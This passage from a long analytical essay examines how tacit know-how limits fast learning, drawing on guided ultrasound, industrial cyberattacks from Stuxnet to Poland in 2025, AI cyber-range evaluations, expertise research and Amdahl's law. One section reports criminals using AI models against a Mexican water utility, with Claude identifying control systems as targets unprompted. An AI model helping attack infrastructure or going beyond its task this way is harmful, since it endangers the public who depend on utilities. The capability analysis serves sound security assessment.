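Ultrasound probably went so much better than the laboratory work mainly because of the feedback. The heart software analyzes the same picture the nurse sees and gives what *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Amyloidosis* calls turn-by-turn instructions. When the nurse tilts the probe, the picture changes at once, and the software can correct the next movement. The lung software even saves the image automatically when it is good enough, so the operator does not have to judge that. If the software gives a correction every five seconds, the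 operator gets 120 in a ten-minute scan. In Active Site's DNA task, test results came back within a day, so even a participant who submitted a sample at every session would have received fewer than 40 in eight weeks. Participants also could not tell from a bad result which of many earlier actions had caused it.

The task is also narrow. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* explains that heart scanning led the field partly because its standard views are well defined. Developers could therefore train software to recognise a good picture and the movements that lead to it, which builds much of the sonographer's know-how into the software. The nurse supplies a steady hand and follows directions, and specialists still interpret the images. By contrast, Active Site's participants had to decide for themselves what to do, what to use and whether it had worked, and the models received only what participants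 typed or photographed.

Guided scanning has been less successful in ordinary practice. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, followed ten beginners in rural and remote Australia who used heart-scanning software from the same company as in the 2021 study. The beginners had more training than the American nurses, including a day of hands-on teaching. Of 181 patients, 72% had diagnostic-quality images from the position beside the breastbone, 55% had them from the position near the tip of the heart, and only 45% had both.

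The Australian researchers scored the images differently, so the drop from the 2021 figures partly reflects a different standard. Scans were more often complete after an operator's first ten, but the effect disappeared when Wright and colleagues allowed for differences between operators. The people who did the most scans may have been better from the start, rather than improved with practice. The researchers consider the method suitable for occasional use when no sonographer is available, but not as a routine replacement.

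An AI that watched laboratory beginners' hands through a camera could give them an experience closer to the nurses', and Olvera expects this to help. In the first attempt at Los Alamos, volunteers found the video and voice guidance distracting, had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and mostly went back to reading text. Better cameras and models could fix those problems, but they would help less with work such as cell culture, where a mistake may not show until the next day.

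## Attacks on industrial plant

An AI may not need robots or human helpers where computers already control the machines. Power stations, refineries and waterworks depend on industrial control systems, the computers and sensors that run their machinery. Someone who breaks into one of these systems can operate heavy equipment while on another continent.

Using industrial equipment to cause a particular effect is harder than gaining control of it. Suppose an intruder in a waterworks can close a valve labelled V-203. He cannot learn from the label what the valve feeds, whether another pipe takes over when it closes, or how soon somebody will notice and open it by hand. The staff know these things, but an outsider has to find them out, and what he learns may be no use at the next waterworks. Breaking in mostly takes knowledge of computers, which is much the same everywhere and largely published.

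Stuxnet is the best-studied attack on industrial plant. Langner (2013), a German specialist in control systems, wrote about it in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and described three layers in such an attack: the ordinary computers through which the software spreads, the controllers that run the equipment, and the equipment itself, where the damage happens. An attacker has to understand all three.

### Stuxnet

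Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A small Belarusian company discovered it in 2010. Researchers later realised that somebody had submitted an earlier version to a virus-scanning website in 2007. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, though neither government has officially confirmed this.

Stuxnet's makers needed to know a lot about the Natanz plant. Its centrifuges, an old design that had reached Iran through Pakistan, broke down so often that Iranian engineers had devised their own protection system to keep the plant running while machines failed. The first version of Stuxnet attacked this system. Langner thinks Pakistan probably never had one like it, so an expert on the original design would not have known about it. He also wrote that nobody could have learned enough about the plant from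 its network traffic and computer settings alone.

The makers seem to have had three other sources:

- **Specialists.** Western agencies had sabotaged Iran's programme before by supplying it with faulty equipment, and Langner suspects that the same experts helped with Stuxnet.
- **An agent.** In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information from inside Natanz.
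- **Real machines.** Schneier, in *More Stuxnet News*, quotes a New York Times report that Israel had run centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's at its Dimona nuclear site to test the software.

The reports about the agent and the tests rely on anonymous sources, but if accurate, they would explain how the software was matched so closely to the plant.

According to press reports, the operation began in about 2006, so two of the world's most capable states apparently spent several years on it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Langner estimated the total delay to Iran's programme at two years, but warned that some of the trouble at Natanz may have had other causes.

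In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used Stuxnet to dispute the common view that cyberattacks let weak countries threaten strong ones cheaply. He argued that turning software into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally suppose. In his view, cyber weapons slightly increase the power that strong states already have over weak ones.

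The small amount of damage is poor evidence for this, because Stuxnet's makers may have limited it on purpose. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Langner calculated that destroying every running machine at once would not have delayed the programme by more than the same two years. He thinks the aim was to wear the machines out early and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

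The years of preparation better support Lindsay's view, though some of that effort probably went into staying hidden. The later version of Stuxnet was about a tenth as complex as the earlier one and much easier to detect. Langner thought experienced staff could have heard its effects if they had taken off their ear protection. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered needs less knowledge of the plant.

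### Blackouts in Ukraine and a shutdown in Saudi Arabia

In December 2015 intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian power companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

A year later, much more sophisticated software cut power to part of Kyiv, but only for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had also hoped to cause lasting damage as staff restored the supply, but that mistakes in their software prevented it.

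The intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 also seem to have failed because of a mistake. Their software, now called Triton, interfered with the safety system that shuts the plant down before an accident. They had been in the company's network since about 2014. The plant shut itself down safely in June 2017, and engineers found nothing suspicious. When it shut down again in August, investigators discovered the software. The security company FireEye concluded that the intruders had probably triggered the shutdown by accident while working on a way to cause physical damage.

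Investigators have inferred these intentions from the software, and nobody outside the attacking groups knows what they would have done next. But Triton does illustrate a difficulty that the laser builders and bomb designers, who could fail as often as their budgets allowed, did not have. An intruder who experiments on a working plant may reveal his presence with his first error, so a private test bed is very valuable.

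### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and severe cold, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson.

The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers, but security software stopped them, and the heat stayed on. Signs of intrusion there went back to March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible throughout. The attackers had also stolen sensitive information about how the plant operated.

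A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the wind and solar farms, but the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that a smaller heat plant, serving 50,000 residents, had been attacked on the same day. There the attackers did stop a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that they had spent only 11 days studying the plant. The staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They began restoring the systems about two hours later, while the attackers were still active, and customers never lost heating.

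| Incident | Time inside or preparing | Physical result | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | Several years | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Gradual wear and confusion |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | Up to six hours without power | A blackout |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Probably months | About an hour without power | Possibly lasting damage |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | About three years | Two safe shutdowns | Probably the ability to cause damage |
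| Large heat plant, Poland | Up to nine months | None | Destroyed data and a loss of heating |
| Smaller heat plant, Poland | 11 days | Turbine and water treatment briefly stopped | A shutdown that was slow to repair |

The times are a rough guide at best. Intruders may spend months waiting for orders, and the table omits any attack that investigators never identified. The attack on the smaller Polish plant nearly went unidentified because staff reported the shutdown only for information.

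### Stopping a plant and damaging it

The 11 days in Poland support the objection that crude disruption requires much less site-specific knowledge than precise damage does. Activists with no apparent expertise have caused such disruption. Militarnyi's *Russian Hackers Attack Hydroelectric Power Plant in Poland* describes how pro-Russian hackers twice attacked a small hydroelectric plant in 2025, stopped its generator by changing settings more or less blindly, and then published a recording.

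Plants are built to stop safely, so a shutdown is usually the easiest thing for an intruder to cause and for the staff to reverse. In Ukraine and Poland, the defenders were the ones who knew the plant, and they had it working again within hours. That protection would be weaker if attackers struck too many plants at once for the available skilled staff to handle, or if a heating plant's pipes froze before the staff could restart it.

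Standardised equipment also reduces what an attacker has to learn. The Polish wind and solar farms used controllers from the same few manufacturers, and the attackers had partly automated their work. Langner warned in 2013 that although Stuxnet's target was unique, its methods could be used elsewhere. He thought that people could teach the general approach in schools and eventually build it into algorithms, and that an attacker would not need the resources of a state. Preparation seems to have become faster. After another blackout in Ukraine in October 2022, the security company Mandiant estimated that the attackers might have developed the industrial part of their operation in as little as two months.

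Much of the remaining site-specific knowledge is recorded. A modern plant keeps wiring diagrams, control programs, alarm lists, maintenance reports and years of sensor readings because its engineers need them. An intruder who steals these files has what Cowan, David and Foray called the codebook. A language model could read it in an afternoon, while a human team might need months to make sense of it.

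The files should be enough for an attacker to identify the important equipment and stop it. They are less reliable for causing precise damage, partly because plants change and drawings fall out of date, just as the F-1 engines differed from their drawings. A more basic problem is that sensor readings come almost entirely from normal operation. Lasting damage happens outside that range, where even the plant's owners have hardly any data. Engineers can calculate some of what would happen there from physics, but Stuxnet's makers, who had excellent information, apparently still wanted to test their software on real centrifuges.

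### AI in simulated networks

AI has recently become very good at the part of an attack on industrial plant that depends on knowledge of computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the hardest of its cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range's designers had not deliberately left any way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section of the network without human help, and both did so in every run they completed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and GPT-6 Astra 11 times out of 11 before a technical fault stopped its last run. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have had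 about a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so an attacker could afford many attempts.

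Zero Energy represents the Windows network of a fictional commercial research company. Despite its name, it has no power plant, so the result is not direct evidence about controlling a physical process.

Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, does include industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model failed to complete it in April 2026. The failure was weak evidence that industrial knowledge is a barrier, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the attempt did not properly test its ability to handle the controls. A later version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

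At that success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But AISI's ranges at the time had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while at a real plant one failed attempt might prevent any more. A simulated plant also behaves only in ways its designers thought of, so it cannot include an undocumented repair or a sticking valve that only the night shift knows about.

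Tests on physical equipment are therefore more informative. In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models achieved every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They navigated systems they had not seen before, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

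Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but the test is still the best evidence that unfamiliar controls no longer slow attackers much. If the 11 days of study at the smaller Polish plant were mostly spent working out what was connected to what, an AI could probably have reduced them to hours. But moving equipment in a laboratory does not require the knowledge that Stuxnet's makers worked so hard to get. An AI would still have to get that knowledge from an insider, a very good simulation or machines of its own.

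Criminals have begun to use AI against real utilities. Claw Times relays a Dragos report that attackers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a January 2026 intrusion at a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the technical work and identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being asked to look for them. The value of such systems is textbook knowledge, but Claude would have had to learn details such as which pump was most critical to the city from the utility itself.

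## Why people take years to become skilled

The people with the know-how in these cases had usually spent years acquiring it, as the nuclear weapons designers did in their apprenticeships. Psychologists who study why skill takes so long to acquire have mainly looked at chess, music and sport, where it is easy to tell who is better.

### What chess masters see

The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Masters could look at a position for five seconds and then set it up again from memory almost perfectly.

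In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated a test of memory for chess positions with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at positions from real games, with about 25 pieces each. On average the master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the same pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from knowing chess, not from a better general memory.

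Chase and Simon thought that a chess master saw familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where a beginner saw separate pieces. They did not expect players to describe such a fast process, so they timed the pauses as each player put the pieces of a position back. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart counted as one chunk. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three common types, such as a chain of pawns. The experiment recovered part of the knowledge that the master used but could not list.

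The 1973 study tested only three players, but its main result has held up. *Expert Chess Memory*, a later repeat by Gobet and Simon, confirmed that the chunks were real and found that masters' chunks were much larger than the 1973 study had found. Masters also have a small advantage on random boards, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*.

Simon and a colleague estimated from a computer simulation that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, or familiar patterns of pieces, though critics think this is too many. Learning that many in ten years would mean learning about 14 a day. But the theory assumes that a person can memorise a chunk in about eight seconds, so memorising all 50,000 would take only 111 hours. If both figures are roughly right, memorising takes up very little of the decade. Most of the time must go on seeing the patterns in games, relearning forgotten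 ones, and learning which moves suit each pattern.

### Ten years of practice

Simon and Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, collected similar findings from music, mathematics, tennis, swimming and running. They argued that differences between experts came mostly from how much "deliberate practice" each had done, meaning activities designed, usually by a teacher, to improve performance, and done with full attention, repetition and immediate feedback. They did not count playing for fun or performing for money.

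Ericsson and colleagues studied 30 violin students in West Berlin. Professors picked out ten who might become international soloists and ten who were good, and the other ten were training to be music teachers. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they began. The potential soloists had practised the most, followed by the good students and then the trainee teachers.

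Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups.

| Group | Hours of practice alone by age 18, West Berlin | Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
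| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised about twice as much as the rest. One of the good violinists recalled practising about 3,100 hours and another more than 21,000. Both studies have small samples and rely on memories of childhood, but the Cleveland study is strong enough to cast doubt on the claim that practice separates the best from the good.

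A much larger analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald in 2014, which combined results from more than 11,000 people, supports the same conclusion. Practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions, according to *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016). (The team published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and Macnamara and Maitra use 23% for music.) The overall figure was about 12%, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014). With a link of that strength, the more practised of two people picked at random would be the better performer about 61% of the time.

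Ericsson objected that his critics counted too much as deliberate practice. He said their analysis of sport included play, competitions and even watching games on television. Including these would weaken the measured link between practice and skill, but it does not explain the Cleveland results, because Macnamara and Maitra asked about practice alone, as Ericsson had.

The dispute over practice is about why some people become better than others, not why everyone takes so long. If every violinist practised for the same 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their skill, even though they all needed it to become skilled. Every violinist in the Cleveland study had been playing for at least ten years.

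The amount of practice people need varies a great deal. Gobet and Campitelli found that some chess players needed only about 3,000 hours to become masters, while others needed more than 23,000. Ten years is therefore typical for reaching the top of a competitive field, but it isn't a fixed requirement.

### Slow starters at the top

Early progress is also a poor guide to who gets furthest. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top athletes, scientists, musicians and chess players. Young stars and adult stars were nearly 90% different people. Chess players who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth. World-class athletes had practised their own sport less than national-class athletes and played two other sports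 for nine years, on average.

Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied early experience may help people learn later. Critics reply that studying only the elite can by itself produce the patterns that suggest this. If early talent and later improvement both help people reach the top, anyone who got there after a weak start must have improved unusually fast. Within the elite, a weak start therefore goes with rapid improvement, even though a strong start helps people in general. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes the researcher Michel Nivard making this objection, and *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports it with simulations and data from chess and athletics.

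The review itself reports that athletes who compete internationally as juniors are 49 times as likely as others to do so as adults. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* accepts that late developers are common at the top, but does not accept that early success or specialisation holds people back. The review is therefore good evidence that many of the best people progressed slowly, but weak evidence that this made them the best.

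### A surgeon's first 250 operations

Surgery is closer than chess to the manual know-how used in factories and laboratories, and its mistakes can take years to show. In *The Surgical Learning Curve for Prostate Cancer Control after Radical Prostatectomy*, Vickers and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 men with prostate cancer whose prostates were removed by one of 72 surgeons at four American medical centres. After adjusting for how serious each cancer was, they estimated that the cancer would return within five years in 17.9% of patients whose surgeon had done ten such operations before, and in 10.7% of those whose surgeon had done 250. That is one fewer recurrence for every 14 patients. Results improved little beyond about 250 operations.

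Some of this gap may not come from learning, because surgeons with poor results may get fewer patients or stop performing the operation. Bianco and colleagues found in 2010 that even among experienced surgeons, some had recurrence rates more than twice as high as others.

Few surgeons reach 250 operations quickly. Savage and Vickers reported in 2009 that about 80% of the American surgeons who did this operation performed fewer than ten a year. At ten a year, 250 operations take 25 years. A specialist who does 100 a year reaches 250 in two and a half years, before any five-year results are available. Surgeons must therefore learn largely from earlier signs, such as a laboratory report on whether the cancer reached the edge of the tissue they removed.

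The skill was also quite specific. Vickers and colleagues studied the keyhole version of the operation in 2009 and found that recurrence had hardly fallen after a surgeon had done 250 operations, and was clearly lower only after 750. Surgeons with experience of open surgery did worse than those who had started with the keyhole method.

### When experience teaches

Long experience does not always produce skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had reached opposite views of expert intuition, worked out where they agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who often chose a good course of action at once, without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army and found that his confident judgements predicted almost nothing.

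They concluded that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to indicate what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Picking shares and forecasting distant political events fail the first, so experience may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Poker meets both despite the luck, because the odds are stable and good players can learn them.

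Nurses caring for premature babies could often spot a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they could not say how. This is close to Polanyi's idea that people know more than they can tell. Researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and listed the signs they had used. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Careful interviewing turned part of the nurses' judgement into something a newcomer could read, though the newcomer would still have to learn what each sign looks like in a real baby.

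The two conditions may help explain why practice accounted for so little of the variation in professional performance, though such performance is also hard to measure. Another reason is that people at work mostly repeat what they can already do, and Ericsson argued that routine work may bring no further improvement. Typesetters with about ten years' experience became between 58% and 97% more productive within 20 weeks when their employer offered a bonus, so they had evidently spent much of those ten years working without learning.

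### What takes the time

Most jobs give people few chances to practise the part that matters. Ericsson and colleagues point out that a baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with perhaps one or two relevant to a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred. The best evidence that the number of cases affects results comes from the prostate surgeons, whose patients did better as the surgeons handled more cases.

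Trowbridge and Cason tested the effect of feedback directly in 1932 by having blindfolded people draw lines of a set length over and over. Those who were told how far off each line was improved quickly, while those who were told nothing hardly improved. The evidence about delayed feedback in real work is less direct. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who seldom learn what they missed, but he was arguing from their working conditions and did not measure their skill.

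Fatigue limits how much people can practise in a day. Ericsson and colleagues cite training studies that found less benefit from practice beyond two hours a day and almost none beyond four. In their own study, the two better groups of violinists practised for about three and a half hours a day, in sessions of about 80 minutes, and napped three times as much as a group of future music teachers. At that rate, 10,000 hours of practice take nearly eight years, while someone who could concentrate for all 16 waking hours would need less than two.

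Daily practice may be limited partly by people's willingness to do it. In early experiments, people did mental multiplication for 12 hours a day with little decline in performance, but came to hate it. Practicing longer each day can also get people trained sooner, even when it takes more hours in total. When Baddeley and Longman taught postal workers to type in the 1970s, those who trained for one hour a day learned the keyboard in about 35 hours, and those who trained for four needed about 50. But the four-hour group finished in under three weeks, while the one-hour group took about seven.

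Bodily control keeps improving long after a person understands the task. Crossman reported in 1959 that workers on cigar-making machines kept getting faster for about two years and some three million cigars, until the machine's speed became the limit. Where a skill needs strength or endurance, the body also has to adapt gradually. Athletes and musicians who increase their training too fast injure themselves, and Ericsson and colleagues describe successful athletes aged 9 to 11 who trained very hard, burned out and gave up their sport.

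A good teacher can save a learner from spending months on a bad method. People learning Morse code used to stop improving for long periods, and psychologists thought this was a normal part of learning until a different training method avoided it. Ericsson and colleagues also cite educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's finding that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98% of pupils in an ordinary class. That result was probably exceptional. VanLehn's 2011 review found a smaller benefit, which would put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 79%. Few people can afford a tutor for ten years, though.

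Finally, each person has to learn the skill from the beginning. The inexperienced surgeons in the 2007 study worked at leading hospitals, most with highly practised colleagues nearby, but their patients still had more recurrences. One generation can pass better methods and equipment to the next. The winner of the 1896 Olympic marathon was only about a minute faster than the entry standard for large races such as Boston's a century later. Two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to perform his violin concerto because they thought it unplayable. Elite violinists now treat it as standard, but the students in Cleveland had still begun at about five years old and practised for thousands of hours.

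## What the cases share, and whether a faster learner escapes the limit

An AI system, unlike a violinist, can start with whatever an earlier copy has learned. How much that would help depends on what delayed people. The table lists one example of each kind of case, plus the sapphire measurement, and separates the time that passed from the work people did once they were trying hard.

| Case | What was missing | Who had it | Time that passed | Work it took | What ended the delay |
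|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA laser copies | The layout, and which tolerances mattered | People with a working laser | Months, and some groups gave up | Visits, telephone calls and rebuilding | Contact with a successful builder |
| Sapphire measurement | Fine adjustments and patience | The Moscow group | About 20 years | About three weeks together | Visits |
| Soviet atomic bomb | How to make the parts | American and British staff | Four years | Four years, with top priority and a large staff | Repeated experiments and a new industry |
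| Fogbank | A useful impurity | Nobody | About eight years | About two years in the new factory | Chemical analysis |
| New car line | Where faults would appear | Nobody | Eight weeks to remove most defects | The same eight weeks | Changes to tools and parts |
| Intel's early transfers | Which differences between factories mattered | Nobody | Up to a year | Months of emergency work | Copying everything that might matter |
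| Chinese fighter engines | Casting and durability | Foreign manufacturers | About three decades | Long testing, with interruptions | Repeated redesign |
| Toyota's methods at GM | Trust, and habits of solving problems | Toyota and NUMMI staff | More than two decades | About three years at NUMMI | Toyota managers at NUMMI, slow adoption elsewhere |
| Robots folding boxes | Manual skill | Most people | Decades | More than 500,000 hours of recordings | Training on those recordings |
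| Beginners growing cells | Sterile technique, and an eye for healthy cells | Trained biologists | Up to eight weeks | At most 156 hours in the laboratory | Practice, videos and AI advice |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | What the equipment did | The plant's staff | 11 days | 11 days | Study from inside the network |

The delays were often much longer than the work itself took. Western physicists were not trying to match the Moscow measurements for much of those 20 years, and the Fogbank pilot plant had no money for part of its eight years. Using these delays to measure difficulty would therefore greatly overestimate how long an AI would need. Fighter engines are the main exception, because China worked on them for most of the three decades, though money sometimes ran short.

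### Unnoticed details, trained bodies and working groups

Some of the missing know-how consisted of details that nobody had noticed, such as the impurity in Fogbank or the length of a cooling hose at Intel. Once found, each took only a sentence to explain, so nearly all the time went into the search. An AI could not have found these details by reading more, because nobody had recorded them, but it might have found them sooner by measuring more things and choosing better tests.

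Bodily skill took practice, but engineers could often change the job to require less of it. Casting could replace much of the F-1's welding, and guidance software let nurses scan hearts after an hour of teaching. Robots have now learned some manual jobs from recordings of people. Bodily skill therefore seems a weaker obstacle than the bicycle example suggests, except where the work depends on touch.

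A working group's know-how was harder to transfer than its content would suggest. GM took decades to adopt methods that its staff could see in use at NUMMI. NUMMI and the Barrow shipyard improved much sooner because experienced outsiders joined the work. If AI copies did every job in a factory, they would not have to win each other's trust. But an AI that relied on human workers would have GM's problem, because workers who distrust management keep what they know to themselves.

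### Which causes of slow learning an AI shares

People learn slowly partly because they tire and retire, and because each newcomer starts with almost nothing. An AI shares none of these limits. A violinist can practise for only a few hours a day, while a robot can practise for as long as its motors stay cool. (AI companies do withdraw old models, and a new model may have to relearn a skill if nobody kept the training data.)

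A trained neural network can also be easy to copy even when nobody can explain how it does its task. Nobody can state the rule by which Generalist's robots fold a box, just as cyclists cannot state how they balance, but Generalist can copy the network to another robot of the same type. Much of the trouble in the older cases arose because know-how that people could not explain was also impossible to copy.

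An AI still has to wait for results. Suppose 100 surgical robots each removed one cancerous prostate a day and pooled what they learned. On the third day they would pass 250 operations, the point after which human surgeons' results improved little. But they would have to wait five years to find out which cancers had returned within that time, and by then they would have done more than 180,000 operations. If the early signs had been misleading, they would have repeated the same mistake in more patients than any surgeon could treat. Crystal growth, cell division and bearing wear also take time, however fast an AI learns.

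Current AI needs far more data than a person does to learn physical work. A new packer can learn to fold a box in minutes, but Generalist's model first needed recordings that would take one person many lifetimes to make. The same recordings serve for many tasks, so the amount of recording per task falls as the robots learn more tasks.

### How much faster thinking would help

If thinking becomes s times faster, but a share w of a project consists of waiting for physical processes, the whole project speeds up by

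speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl applied the same reasoning in 1967 to adding processors to a computer. If 40% of a project's time is physical waiting and the rest is thinking, thinking ten times faster makes the whole project about 2.2 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it 2.5 times faster, because the waiting remains.

The limit of 2.5 holds only if the amount of waiting stays the same. For example, a 100-day project might consist of 60 days of thinking and 20 two-day trials, run one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

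| Change | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 40 | 2.5 times |
| The 20 trials run in five rounds of four | 10 | 10 times |
| Better choices, so that three rounds are enough | 6 | 17 times |
| Simulation, so that one final round is enough | 2 | 50 times |

The number of rounds therefore matters more than the number of trials, and five rounds is realistic for some work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio that ran 44 trials in five rounds of a day or two each. At two days per round, the five rounds would take about ten days, while running the same trials one at a time would take 88.

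Some waiting cannot be split up. If 10 of the 40 days are a single endurance test, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however the other trials are arranged. A jet engine that has to last thousands of hours between overhauls needs long endurance tests, though engineers can shorten them by running the engine harder than an airline would.

Much of what looks like thinking time is spent waiting for other people. If 20 of the 60 days counted as thinking are spent waiting for a permit or a late delivery, instant thinking cuts the total from 100 days to 60, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. TSMC's chairman complained about permits in Arizona, and the Fogbank factory opened late because of a dispute over safety rules. A much smarter engineer would have waited just as long unless he could also settle the dispute.

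Simulation offers the largest gain in the table, but also the least certain. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages are often predictable even when particular events are not, and a manufacturer usually cares about averages. But chaos is a serious problem for some machines. Engineers working on the F-1 rocket engine had to stop violent oscillations in the burning fuel by trial and error.

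For most of the cases, the more important limit is simply that a simulation contains only what somebody put into it. A model of Fogbank built from the old records would have left out the impurity. Simulation can still narrow down the possible causes.

### Learning from records

An AI might avoid much of the practice by working out experts' know-how from records of their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 written conversations that each ended with a child's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each one. They asked it to write down the steps that expert teachers follow. An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors and turned the tutors' own account into a three-step guide.

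Cho and colleagues then gave each guide to about 90 people who had never tutored maths and asked them to respond to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance given to novices | How far they scored below experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The model's guide, written without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| The model's guide, written from the conversations | −0.09, or slightly above |

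The model's guide was better than the experts' account only when the model had information about what the experts did. This supports Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, and suggests that a computer can sometimes put that untold knowledge into words.

The gain was narrower than the title suggests. Novices who used the model's guide wrote more caring replies than those who used the experts' guide, but Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in how useful the replies were. The model's guide listed praise for the child's effort as a separate step, while the experts' guide offered encouragement as one option among many. GPT-4o scored the replies, including those based on its own advice, though experienced tutors rated a sample to check the scoring method. GPT-4o gave its own unaided replies about the same scores as the experts' replies, which makes it doubtful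 that the scores measured all of the experts' skill.

Tutoring by text also leaves an unusually complete record, because everything the child and the tutor knew about each other was in the conversation. Few workshops have a novice's and an expert's attempts at the same job to compare, and no document at Glasgow recorded how the thread felt.

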